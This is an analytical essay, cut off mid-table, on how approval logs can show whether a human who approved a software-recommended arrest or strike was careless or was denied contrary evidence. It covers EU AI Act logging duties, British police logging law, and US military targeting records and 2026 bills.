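# Recording what human approvers saw: logs as evidence of who was careless and who was denied the evidence

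## What is an approval log, and what question is it meant to answer?

An approval log is an organisation's record of a person approving a use of force that software has recommended. Police forces, immigration agencies and militaries use such software to propose whom to stop or arrest and what to strike, and they often require a person to agree before anything happens. When the action turns out to be a mistake, the log is meant to let someone who was not there tell whether the approver ignored evidence against the recommendation or never received it.

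The *recommending system* is the software that makes the proposal, together with the databases behind it. 404 Media's *ELITE*, a January 2026 article, describes a tool of that name which the data company Palantir has been building for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency. The tool shows possible targets on a map, brings up a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Neither Palantir nor ICE's parent department responded when Fortune (2026) asked how the agency uses the tool. The American military plans strikes in another Palantir product, the Maven Smart System. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this system cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

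The *approver* is the person who must consent, under the rules, before the recommended action goes ahead. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, described a decision from the approver's point of view. A recommendation arrives at 02:47 with a confidence of 0.94, from a model that an allied force supplied. Intelligence staff whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours preparing the intelligence behind it. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty of them to give advice. Approvers in this position are prone to *automation bias*, which *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) defines as the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions even when one's job is to correct them.

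The *reviewer* is anyone who later judges the approval: an investigator, a court, an inspector, a legislature. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) borrows a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, in which an actor has to explain and justify what they did to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Here the approver is the actor and the reviewer is the forum. Brandes also separates the quality of a record from the merits of the decision, which matters here because a strike can hit a lawful target even when the approver was careless, or kill the wrong people even when the approver was careful.

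### One line at 10:42

In a hypothetical case, a system recommends striking a building it identifies as a military store, with a score of 0.87. The score is based on a picture of trucks in a walled yard, but a newer picture shows market stalls there. An officer opens the recommendation and approves it nine seconds later. The strike kills people at the market. A reviewer who asks for the record gets a single line: "this building, score 0.87, approved by X at 10:42."

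An entry in an approval log proves less than it seems to, even about who gave the approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation under an employee's account. Zhao concludes that this entry supports only the claim that the interface logged a confirmation under that account, and that what the employee understood stays "out of reach".

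It is also unclear what X agreed to. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) study approvals of irreversible steps in software workflows, such as merging code. They point out that an entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify which version of the object she approved, or which version of the rules applied. The line recording X's approval would look the same if somebody had changed the coordinates of the building between 10:30 and 10:42.

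The score has a similar defect, since a reviewer can't interpret 0.87 without knowing what it measures. ELITE's score concerns an address, and a high one has no bearing on whether ICE may lawfully arrest the person who lives there. A reviewer who reads 0.87 as "87 per cent likely to be a lawful target" may be giving it a meaning the designers didn't intend, and the officer may have made the same mistake.

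### The four parts

A fuller approval log has four parts, and they answer different questions.

The line at 10:42 comes from the *event log*, the system's own record that something happened, with a time, a user, an input and an output. A good event log would add the model version, the exact coordinates and the time the recommendation opened on the officer's workstation, which is where the nine seconds come from. A reviewer can use the log to establish that the system registered an approval of this recommendation, under this account, at this time. The log cannot show what the system did not record ("No field reveals an event that was never written," in Zhao's words), or whether the officer saw any particular picture.

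A *display record* is a record of what was on the approver's screen, such as a stored image. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a variant in which the system freezes the bundle of evidence it shows the person and notes which version of the software displayed it, so that somebody can rebuild the view later. They tested the storage part on public records of code review, translation and writing assistance. In all 252,386 cases with stored content, the rebuilt content matched its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. This is good evidence that the material survives intact, but they did not test whether the rebuilt screen looks like the original. They also concede that replay cannot recover anything the person saw outside the frozen bundle. In the officer's case, a display record can prove whether the market stalls were visible, but not whether the officer looked at that corner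 of the screen or what was on the monitor next to it.

The *interaction trace* records what the approver opened, enlarged, scrolled through or asked for, and when. It could show that the officer opened the newer picture five seconds in, or asked for newer imagery and was refused. A click is decent evidence that the approver had the item in front of them, but a lack of clicks is weaker evidence of carelessness than it might seem. In The Cove's account, the commander used the ninety seconds to ask the legal officer whose standard applied, then asked the allied intelligence staff a question, both over the radio. A trace of the workstation alone would show almost nothing before the approval, so a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the commander had not checked.

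*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) addresses the same difficulty at the level of the institution. It holds that declaring human oversight does not prove it exists, and recommends checking how long people spend on reviews, how often they reject or correct the machine's output, and what reasons they give. These figures describe a unit's habits. They can make carelessness at 10:42 more or less plausible, but they don't show what happened then, which the reviewer still needs to know.

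The fourth part, the *evidence inventory*, lists the relevant material that existed at the time, including what the approver did not see. Designers tend to leave it out. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running AI agents, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right and would record the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. These are sensible things to record, but they do not include information that was never presented to the approver.

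*Brain API* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much such an omission can hide from an auditor, though in its setting software checks requests against a policy and there is no human approver. The test checked an ordinary log of one proposal and one verdict against six questions an auditor might ask. The log contained the answers to two. The missing answers included what else the system had considered and whether an acceptable alternative was available. An approval log without an inventory has much the same gap. A reviewer can learn from it everything the officer did with the recommendation and still not know that somebody's archive held a picture of a market.

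### Where the contrary evidence can have been

The reviewer is trying to distinguish careless approvals from cases of denied evidence. An approval is *careless* if the approver had contrary evidence, or could easily have had it, and did not use it. *Denied evidence* is contrary evidence that existed, but that nobody showed the approver and that the approver could not reasonably have obtained. The newer picture could have been in any of several places when the officer approved, including some that fit neither term neatly, and the event log would contain the same line in every case.

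| Where the newer picture was at 10:42 | What happened in the nine seconds | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | The stalls were visible beside the score, and the officer approved | Carelessness |
| One click away, unopened | A tab marked "newer imagery" stayed shut | Carelessness, less firmly |
| Requested and refused | The officer asked for newer imagery, got an access refusal and approved without it | Mixed |
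| In a system the officer could not reach | Another agency held the picture, and the officer had neither access nor notice of it | Denied evidence |
| Behind a false or misleading display | The screen showed the old picture under the new picture's date | Denied evidence, or mixed if other cues gave the error away |
| Nowhere | Nobody photographed the yard again until after the strike | Neither |

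Reviewers generally judge approvers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not only on what they had on screen, so the unopened tab counts against the officer. How much it counts depends on facts that a click log alone will not contain. If the tab was one of two, and officers in that unit routinely open it, leaving it shut is hard to defend. If it was one of sixty with the same label, the picture was harder to find than "one click away" suggests.

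Even if the picture was on the screen, that does not settle whether the officer was careless. The stalls may have been only a few pixels in a thumbnail. Or the officer may have seen them and discounted them for a reason, such as a report that the market had shut down a month before. An officer with a reason like that was not careless, whatever happened to the people in the yard. But the reviewer will believe it only if somebody wrote it down at the time because, as Brandes observes, a reader cannot tell an accurate explanation written later from a rationalisation.

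The refused request is the most awkward case. Asking for the picture counts in the officer's favour, since a careful person would do the same, and someone else was responsible for the refusal. But the officer then approved with the doubt unresolved, and whether that was reasonable depends on whether the officer was free to wait or say no. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), which sets out when a record can support a legal finding of fact, includes "was a human able to intervene?" among its test questions. The answer depends on whether the person had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so, and a log of what was done and when doesn't show either.

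When another system holds the evidence, the approver is usually the wrong person to blame. The officer in the invented case could not have asked for a picture without some reason to think it existed. Something similar reportedly happened before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), a surveillance tool had picked up changes at the site that never reached the targeting database.

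A misleading display is harder to classify, as Crootof's account of the USS *Vincennes* shows. In 1988 the American warship's combat system marked an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew shot it down, killing 290 people. The false icon suggests that the crew were denied the evidence, but they also had hard data that contradicted it, including the size of the aircraft, since a fighter is about half as big as an airliner. Crootof treats automation bias as a primary cause. The officer with the misdated picture had no contradicting data, or at least none given in the example, and so has a much better excuse than the crew did.

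If no newer picture existed, the officer can't have ignored one and nobody can have withheld one from the officer. Someone may still be at fault for treating an old picture as good enough, and that could include the officer if the picture's age was on the screen.

### What each part adds

Janssen's test shows precisely why the bare line is inadequate. Call the record *E* and a yes-or-no question about the event *D*. *E* answers *D* only if some procedure *f* gives the true answer, *f*(*E*), in every case within scope. Let *D* be "could the officer have looked at the newer picture before approving?" The true answer is yes if the picture was on the screen or behind the unopened tab. It is no if another agency held the picture where the officer could not access it, or if nobody had taken it yet. But *E*, the line at 10:42, is identical in all of these cases, so any *f* gives the same answer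 for all of them and must be wrong about some. Janssen stresses that sealing the line against tampering does not help, because proof that nobody altered a record adds nothing to what the record contains.

Adding the other parts changes *E*. With a display record, the reviewer can identify the case in which the stalls were on the screen. But the record of the misdated picture becomes more misleading, in a sense, because the stored screen appears to show recent imagery of trucks, which makes the approval look well founded. The interaction trace reveals the refused request and shows that the tab stayed closed.

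Even a detailed record of the officer's workstation still cannot distinguish a newer picture held in another agency's system from one that nobody had taken. In both cases, the screen shows only the old image and the officer has nothing else to open, but the officer was denied evidence only in the first. Only the evidence inventory can separate the two cases, because it establishes what existed at 10:42, who held it and whose accounts could open it. The inventory also exposes the misdated picture, once somebody compares the stored screen with the original file.

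Cobbe, Lee and Singh argued in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that records should be designed around the needs of the later reviewer and cover the whole process, from the purchase of a system to the consequences of its use. They warned that incomplete records can mislead reviewers about where a problem lies. The line at 10:42 could do this, since the officer is the only person it names.

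An inventory is also the easiest part to get wrong or to fake. Brandes made 164 variants of three invented decision records, each with a single defect. A standard format check rejected only the variants that lacked a required field. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all blank, and a false record passed every mechanical check Brandes devised. An inventory with the entry "no newer imagery held" would also pass, whether or not the entry was true. To find out, the reviewer has to ask whoever operates the cameras for the files and their dates.

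## What must be recorded under European and British law?

The European Union's AI Act contains Europe's most specific rules on what an approval log must hold, but they would not cover the strike at 10:42. The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 2*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, explains that a treaty article leaves national security to the member states, and calls public international law the more appropriate framework for defence.

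The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If an army and a police force buy the same face-matching software, the Act still covers what the police do with it. Counter-terrorism is harder to classify. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. An officer searching for a bombing suspect's face could be serving either, and whether the Act requires any log of the search depends on which one.

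In policing and immigration control, the Act's record-keeping duties apply to *high-risk* systems, most of which it lists in an annex. The list includes some tools for assessing whether a person is likely to offend, and systems for *remote biometric identification*, which identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a reference database. The duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and on the *deployer*, here the police force that uses it. Neither has to comply before December 2027.

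### The minimum for face searches

Only remote biometric identification systems have a fixed minimum for logging. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, lists four things these systems must be able to log.

An invented police case illustrates how much they cover. A constable uses a still from a shop's security camera to search a database of custody photographs. The system returns five faces in order of similarity, with the first scoring 0.71 and the second 0.70. The constable picks the first, a colleague agrees, a sergeant approves the arrest, and officers take the man from his home. A custody register that the constable could have opened showed that the man was in a cell in another county on the night of the burglary.

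| What Article 12(3) requires | What the log would hold |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | 14:02 to 14:31 |
| Reference database searched | Custody photographs |
| Input data that led to a match | The still from the shop |
| People who verified the result | The constable and the colleague |

Read literally, the list includes the picture put into the system but omits the face it returned, the similarity score and the other four candidates. The first two faces had nearly equal scores, which was a good reason to hesitate. The log would not show whether the constable saw both scores and ignored the warning, or saw only the top face and never had a warning.

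The minimum log includes no record of what the constable was shown and almost none of how the constable interacted with the system. The Act does not say that a "use" means one search, so a logged use of twenty-nine minutes is not evidence of a careful check. If the constable ran a dozen searches in that session, they may have spent only a few seconds on this man's face.

The record contains only one part of an evidence inventory, the name of the database. A reviewer can learn from the name where the system searched, but not what the database contained that afternoon, because police forces add and delete photographs all the time. The name also doesn't show that the custody register existed.

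The rule on input data has another gap, because it covers only searches that produced a match. Suppose the constable had searched three times with the original still and found no match, then matched the man only after sharpening and cropping it. The three failed searches would be a reason to doubt the match, but the log would have to include only the altered image and could omit the original.

There is a respectable privacy argument for this. When police point a live camera at a street, almost none of the people who walk past produce a match, so a log of all the input would store innocent people's faces. The argument is much weaker for a single still that police already hold in a case file.

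The log must name the people who verify an identification under a separate rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*. That rule bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the recital on this rule in Mishcon de Reya's copy, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically. Two confirmations from two accounts might therefore satisfy the rule, although Zhao's example of the approved email showed that a confirmation from an account proves little about what anyone understood.

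Police forces may not need a second person to verify a match, because the two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It is unclear whether the log must then name anyone. Article 12 refers to the people who verified the result "as referred to in Article 14(5)", so a government that has waived that verification could argue that there is nobody to name. The more natural reading may be that the log must still name whoever did check the match. Under either reading, the rule covers people who confirm an identification, so the log need not name the sergeant who approved the arrest.

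### Could the general duty fill the gaps?

The four items are a minimum, and a broader duty applies to every high-risk system, including those with no such minimum. Article 12(1) requires that the system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. Under Article 12(2), these are events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

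This arguably includes the approver's behaviour. The risks in question include risks to fundamental rights, such as wrongful arrest. A face-matching system can present that risk when approvers confirm the top face without looking at it. Article 14 also requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. A force probably could not monitor any of that without knowing which scores and candidates its officers saw and what they did next.

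*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) similarly argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confused roles or from oversight that nobody really exercised. It proposes a minimum set of further records, including transfers of authority, the points at which a person was supposed to exercise oversight, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, and who owned the final decision. Its two examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong advice. In the constable's case, the proposed records would supply much of an interaction trace and would probably cover the sergeant's part.

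The text also supports a narrower reading. All three purposes in Article 12(2) concern the system, so a provider could argue that it can detect a drop in accuracy from aggregate figures, without knowing how long a particular officer spent on a particular face. The logging only has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate. The ability to record events also does not obviously include the ability to store what was on the screen.

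The general duty probably covers the similarity score and the candidate list, since both are outputs of the system and are needed to monitor a face matcher. Whether it covers the screen and the time spent on each face is arguable. It is least likely to cover the evidence inventory, because most of that lies outside the system. The custody entry, for example, was in another database, so a log of the face matcher's own events would not include it, however complete the log was.

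The most detailed official advice so far tends to support the broad reading, though not on every point. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published a non-binding guide that uses a face-recognition system for staff attendance as a worked example. The system's log would hold the four required items, plus the person identified, whether there was a match, the confidence level, any errors, the camera and the place. These additions fill the gap on scores and might also cover failed searches, but they don't include the runner-up candidates or what the screen showed.

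Oddly, AESIA suggests a fuller record of human judgement for a system that helps choose employees for promotion: the assessors' scores, comments and notes, and the justification for each decision. The guide's section on human oversight uses the example of insulin delivery and lists doses, glucose levels and alerts, but not what a doctor or patient saw before acting. A police force that used the guide as a checklist could easily leave the approver out of its logs.

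The provider's duty to collect data on how its system performs after sale does not cover the "sensitive operational data" of police deployers, and neither does the deployer's duty to report risks and serious incidents. The company that designed a screen showing only the top-ranked face might therefore never learn that the screen had led to a wrongful arrest.

### Standards and starting dates

Providers will probably use technical standards to work out what they must log. If the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

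Two draft standards bear on approval logs. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging that European standards bodies plan to adopt. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* expects it to give concrete guidance on logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight together, so a rule about what approvers saw would fit better there. AESIA listed both as still in development in December 2025. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) still described the AI Act standards as documents for the standardisation committee to publish.

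AESIA's guide already ties logging to risk management. The provider lists the risks and its measures against them, then decides for each measure whether an event is worth recording. A provider that never lists inattentive approvers as a risk will therefore have no reason to log what they did.

The duties have not yet begun. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include police face matching, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in producing standards and in setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 12, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows.

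The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model went on sale. If a police force bought a face matcher in 2029, but the model had first gone on sale in November 2027 and its design had not changed, the Act would not require a log from it until August 2030. The omnibus moved the cut-off sixteen months later, so models first sold during those months also qualify for the exemption or delay.

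The omnibus may still help fill the gaps, because it added Article 26, on deployers, to the provisions that the European Commission must explain in guidelines. Those guidelines could specify which parts of the approver's work police forces should record.

### Six months, and the police file

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs, so far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Providers have the same duty under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces. The six-month minimum is not guaranteed, because other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. The man whom the constable picked out could easily need more than six months to find a lawyer and learn that software was involved. AESIA advises against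 destroying records involved in legal proceedings without authorisation, but this protects him only if proceedings start while the log still exists.

When police run a face search on stored footage, which the Act calls *post-remote* identification, Article 26(10) separately requires them to document each use in the relevant police file. This record may last longer than the system logs, as case files often do. But the article does not specify what the entry must contain, so "face search, one match, confirmed" might well be enough. The market surveillance authority and the data protection authority can ask to see the documentation, apart from sensitive operational data. Forces must also send these authorities annual reports, which may combine several deployments. Under a change made by the omnibus, equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights must go through the market surveillance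 authority to get records kept under the Act, although they keep any powers they have under other laws.

Article 26(10) also forbids police from using the output of such a search as the sole basis for a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person. To show after the arrest that it had obeyed this rule, the force would need evidence of what else the officers considered, which the minimum log does not contain.

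The article requires deletion in one situation. Police who use post-remote identification in a targeted search for a suspect must request authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative one whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They do not need authorisation to make a first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses a request, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. Deletion protects the person they were looking for, but it may also destroy the images a reviewer would need in order to see what officers had in front of them before the refusal.

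### The reason for opening a record

European police already have a logging duty separate from the AI Act. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's 2016 data protection law for policing, covers automated systems that process personal data, whether or not they use AI. It requires logs of at least collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data.

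This requirement is in some ways more useful for the constable's case than the AI Act's minimum. A log of consultations would show whether the constable opened the custody register before the arrest. If the constable opened it and read the entry, the arrest looks careless or worse. If the constable did not open it, a reviewer who knows the entry existed can tell from the log that a relevant record went unopened. In effect, the directive requires a limited interaction trace across police databases, but the trace does not show what was on the page or how long anyone spent reading it.

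The justification is only the reason for looking something up, so an officer who had an excellent reason to open a suspect's file may still have had a very poor one for arresting him. The directive also does not clearly require a typed explanation. Under one of its recitals, the justification should be apparent from the identity of the person who consulted the data, as when a burglary detective opens a burglary suspect's file.

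Britain copied the duty into its Data Protection Act 2018 while it was still an EU member. Section 82 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement to log a justification, with effect from August 2025. British police must still log the date and time and, as far as possible, the person's identity.

The government's reasons were that a person who looks at records improperly is unlikely to enter an honest justification, and that it is technically difficult to make law enforcement systems capture a justification.

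Even a false reason has some use, because it commits the officer to a story before anyone knows what the investigation will find. An investigator can compare "burglary inquiry" with the list of burglaries. The doubt about honesty is still fair, since an officer who looks up a former partner will type "intelligence check", and a reviewer who trusts that entry is worse off than one who has no entry. But the government's argument concerns only dishonest users. Most approvers whom a reviewer has to judge will be honest people who were careful, hurried or badly informed, and for them a short note made at the time may be the only credible evidence that they had a reason.

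The technical objection is stronger for old databases than for new ones. Adding a compulsory field to a decades-old system can be expensive, and officers who run many searches in a shift would soon enter the same brief reason every time. A new recommending system could require a reason only when it matters, such as when the top two candidates are nearly tied. British law no longer requires a reason, but the 2025 Act does not prevent a police force from asking for one.

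The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, held closed consultations on its guidance after the change took effect. They covered three topics, including logging, and drew eleven responses in total, some from police and investigatory services (ICO, 2025). The ICO updated its logging guidance on 4 November 2025 (*Guide to Law Enforcement Processing*). Earlier, while the bill was before the House of Lords, the campaign group Open Rights Group (2024) supported amendments on accountability for police use of data more generally.

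According to an ICO guidance page that still lists the reason for access, if a force suspects an officer of looking up a neighbour on the Police National Computer, the log should show "what was available to them at the time". Taken literally, this would require an inventory of the evidence available to the officer, which is close to what a reviewer of approvals needs. But the page requires forces to log much less than that, namely who did what to which record, and when. Under the guidance, forces may use these logs only for checking that processing was lawful, self-monitoring (which includes disciplinary proceedings), keeping data secure, and criminal proceedings. A civil claim for wrongful arrest is not on the list, though a claimant might argue that it is a way of checking lawfulness.

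This duty does not cover joint work by British police and the intelligence services if a designation notice places that work under the intelligence services' own data protection regime, where the police logging section does not apply. Such notices have been possible since November 2025.

The 2025 Act also gives British forces a reason to record more than the logging rule requires. It provides safeguards for people subject to significant adverse decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", including a right to contest the decision and, in most cases, to have a person intervene. A force that arrests people on a system's recommendation will want to show that its approvers were meaningfully involved. If the constable's colleague confirmed the match in two seconds, a log of only the colleague's name and the time of confirmation will not help the force show this.

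## What do armed forces record when a target is approved?

European AI law does not cover military approvals, so what armed forces record depends mostly on their own procedures. The United States has published many of its procedures. Under these, a planned strike can leave a thick file that staff have built over weeks, while a strike on a target that has just appeared leaves mostly chat messages, radio calls and video.

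### A planned target

Some targets go through a planned process instead of reaching an officer as an alert. The public 2013 edition of Joint Publication 3-60, the American manual on joint targeting, describes this process. It assigns responsibility for each step more often than it calls for a signature. Local orders, many of them secret, determine who signs what.

| Step | What it leaves | Who answers for it |
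|---|---|---|
| Database entry | A numbered entry giving the building's location and function | The intelligence analysts who maintain it |
| Target folder | Imagery, coordinates and a statement of why the building matters | The command's target analysts |
| Vetting | Reviewers' agreement or objections | Intelligence staff and outside agencies |
| Validation and legal review | A finding that the target fits the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement | Operations staff, advised by a military lawyer |
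| Collateral damage estimate | The level of analysis, the weapon and any limits on its use | A trained estimator |
| Approval | A prioritised list of targets | The joint force commander or a delegate |
| Post-strike assessment | A damage report and any recommendation to strike again | Intelligence and operations staff |

The database entry shows what the responsible agency believed about the building and, if it has a revision date, how old that belief was. If the entry is wrong, people at later steps can repeat the mistake, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

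The *target folder* is the file on one target. In this example, it would hold the dated picture of the trucks, and later the legal review and the damage estimate. It is the closest thing to an evidence inventory that armed forces routinely keep. But it lists only what the staff collected, so it would not mention a picture that another agency held and nobody asked for.

Vetting is the best chance to find that picture, because people from outside the team that proposed the target check the supporting intelligence. An objection at this stage ("newer imagery shows stalls") would show a reviewer that the contrary evidence existed, who had it and when they raised it. The objection might still not have reached the approver, particularly if the target staff considered it answered and sent up only the final result.

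The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. The lawyer's advice might be recorded as a memorandum, a comment in the folder or just initials. Initials are the least useful record because they don't show which facts the lawyer had. A lawyer who received a picture of trucks and the label "military store" could properly have found no legal objection.

The damage estimate looks like the most rigorous document in the file. A 2009 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, now public, sets out five levels of analysis, which begin with checks on the target and its surroundings and end, for the riskiest strikes, with an estimate of civilian casualties. If that estimate exceeds a set threshold, the decision moves to a more senior commander. However, the method doesn't account for unknown people who happen to be passing through the area. A market that fills a yard two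 mornings a week is close to the worst case for it, so the file can contain a low estimate even when there is a crowd at the target.

The file contains little about the approval itself. The commander approves a list, perhaps at a meeting that covers dozens of targets, and may see a single slide on each. A signature on the list does not show that the commander opened any folder. To find out what was in front of the commander, a reviewer would need the slides, some account of the discussion, and the folder as it stood that day. Staff keep adding to electronic folders, so a copy retrieved a month later may contain a picture that arrived after the meeting.

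The situation can also change between approval and strike. If the commander approved the list on Monday, traders moved into the yard on Wednesday and the strike took place on Thursday, the commander was neither careless nor denied evidence when approving the list. The reviewer would have to ask who was supposed to check on Thursday that nothing had changed, and the signed list probably won't contain that person's name.

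The post-strike report mainly records whether the weapon hit the building and had the intended effect, so it can list a strike as a complete success even if the building was wrongly identified as a military store.

### When there are only minutes

American doctrine uses the term *dynamic targeting* for strikes on targets that staff did not anticipate or did not schedule in time. The steps are to find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The checks are supposed to be the same in substance, but people make many of them in conversation. The approver might sit in an operations centre with several screens, ask a lawyer at the next desk for advice, and give approval aloud.

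The records that remain afterwards are a chat log, the video from the aircraft, the crew's mission report, a duty officer's notes and, if somebody recorded and kept them, the radio calls. These can be better evidence than a target folder, because the records of a planned target are rarely as exact as a chat log. If an analyst types "possible children, south corner" at 14:03 and the strike happens at 14:05, the log shows to the second when the warning entered the chat room.

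But the log doesn't show that the approver was reading that room. Often someone else monitors the chat and relays what seems important by voice, and that person may not have passed on the warning. Stored video may also be sharper than what the approver watched, which could have been a small window on a crowded wall of screens, a feed running a few seconds behind, or a feed from another aircraft. A reviewer who pauses the recording at the right frame on a large monitor may conclude that the children were plainly visible when nobody in the operations centre could have seen them.

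### What Maven keeps

Palantir's Maven Smart System speeds up the preparation of targets, which brings planned strikes closer to fast ones. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, ten times what it could process before Maven. In a sworn declaration quoted in the article, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows used to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets in 96 hours. The declaration was filed in a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's company.

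That is one target roughly every three minutes. This rate does not show how long each approver had, because many people approve targets in parallel and some of the folders may have been years old. The published figures do not include how long anyone spent looking at any of the material.

The Pentagon has not made public whether Maven keeps an image of the approver's screen, a record of which items the approver opened, or the alternatives it ranked lower, nor how long it keeps any such records. It may well keep a great deal. Systems on secret networks usually log who opened which file, for security reasons, and such a log would give a reviewer part of an interaction trace. But outsiders cannot tell whether an investigator could reconstruct what an approver saw at a given moment.

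A chatbot makes it harder to establish what an officer saw before approving a target. If the officer asks it for a summary of the intelligence on a building, the same question an hour later may produce different wording or different content. A reviewer can recover the exact text the officer read only if the system stored it.

### What Pentagon policy requires

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that its AI should be "traceable". This principle is mostly about engineering rather than approval logs. Relevant personnel should understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and design documents should be auditable. A supplier could go a long way towards satisfying the principle by documenting the training data and every test of a target-recognition model, even if the system recorded nothing about individual approvals.

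Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, is the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. According to the department's summary, people who authorise the use of these weapons must also do so with "appropriate care". A reviewer would need some record of what approvers did to judge whether they met that standard.

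A bigger problem is that the directive may not cover software that recommends targets. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which strike only targets that a person has selected, but it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". That exclusion plausibly applies to planning software that recommends a building and leaves a person to order the strike through other channels. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, the directive's rules on testing and human judgement would apply to Maven, though Maven would still need a separate rule on what to store.

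On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary asking how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and no new text appears to have come out since.

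The Pentagon's December 2023 instruction on civilian harm may be the most useful policy for a reviewer, although it isn't about AI. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) described it as marching orders for the entire department. The instruction requires commands to assess reports that their operations have harmed civilians, which gives someone a reason to collect the folder, the chat log and the video while they still exist. The assessment is meant to establish whether harm occurred and to learn from it. It need not settle whether the approver was careless, but it can preserve the material for an investigation that does.

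According to Just Security, the civilian-harm policies remain intact on paper, but their resources have shrunk drastically since early 2025, and the cuts have reached harm assessments and after-action reviews. The instruction still requires commands to assess reports, but with fewer people to do it, more of the perishable evidence will probably disappear before anyone asks for it. Outsiders cannot judge how much will be lost.

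### The record clauses in Congress

Several members of Congress tried in 2026 to turn parts of this policy into law. Two bills contain nearly identical record clauses. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. In July Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile put its own rules into section 1647 of the annual defence authorisation bill.

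| Text | What somebody must record | Which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly, section 3(b)(5) | "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" | Autonomous weapons and any military "artificial intelligence capability" |
| Schiff, section 3(b)(2)(C) | The same items without "relevant", plus the actions of a designated commander | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, including to recommend targets |
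| Beyer | Nothing expressly | Autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems, a term the bill doesn't define |
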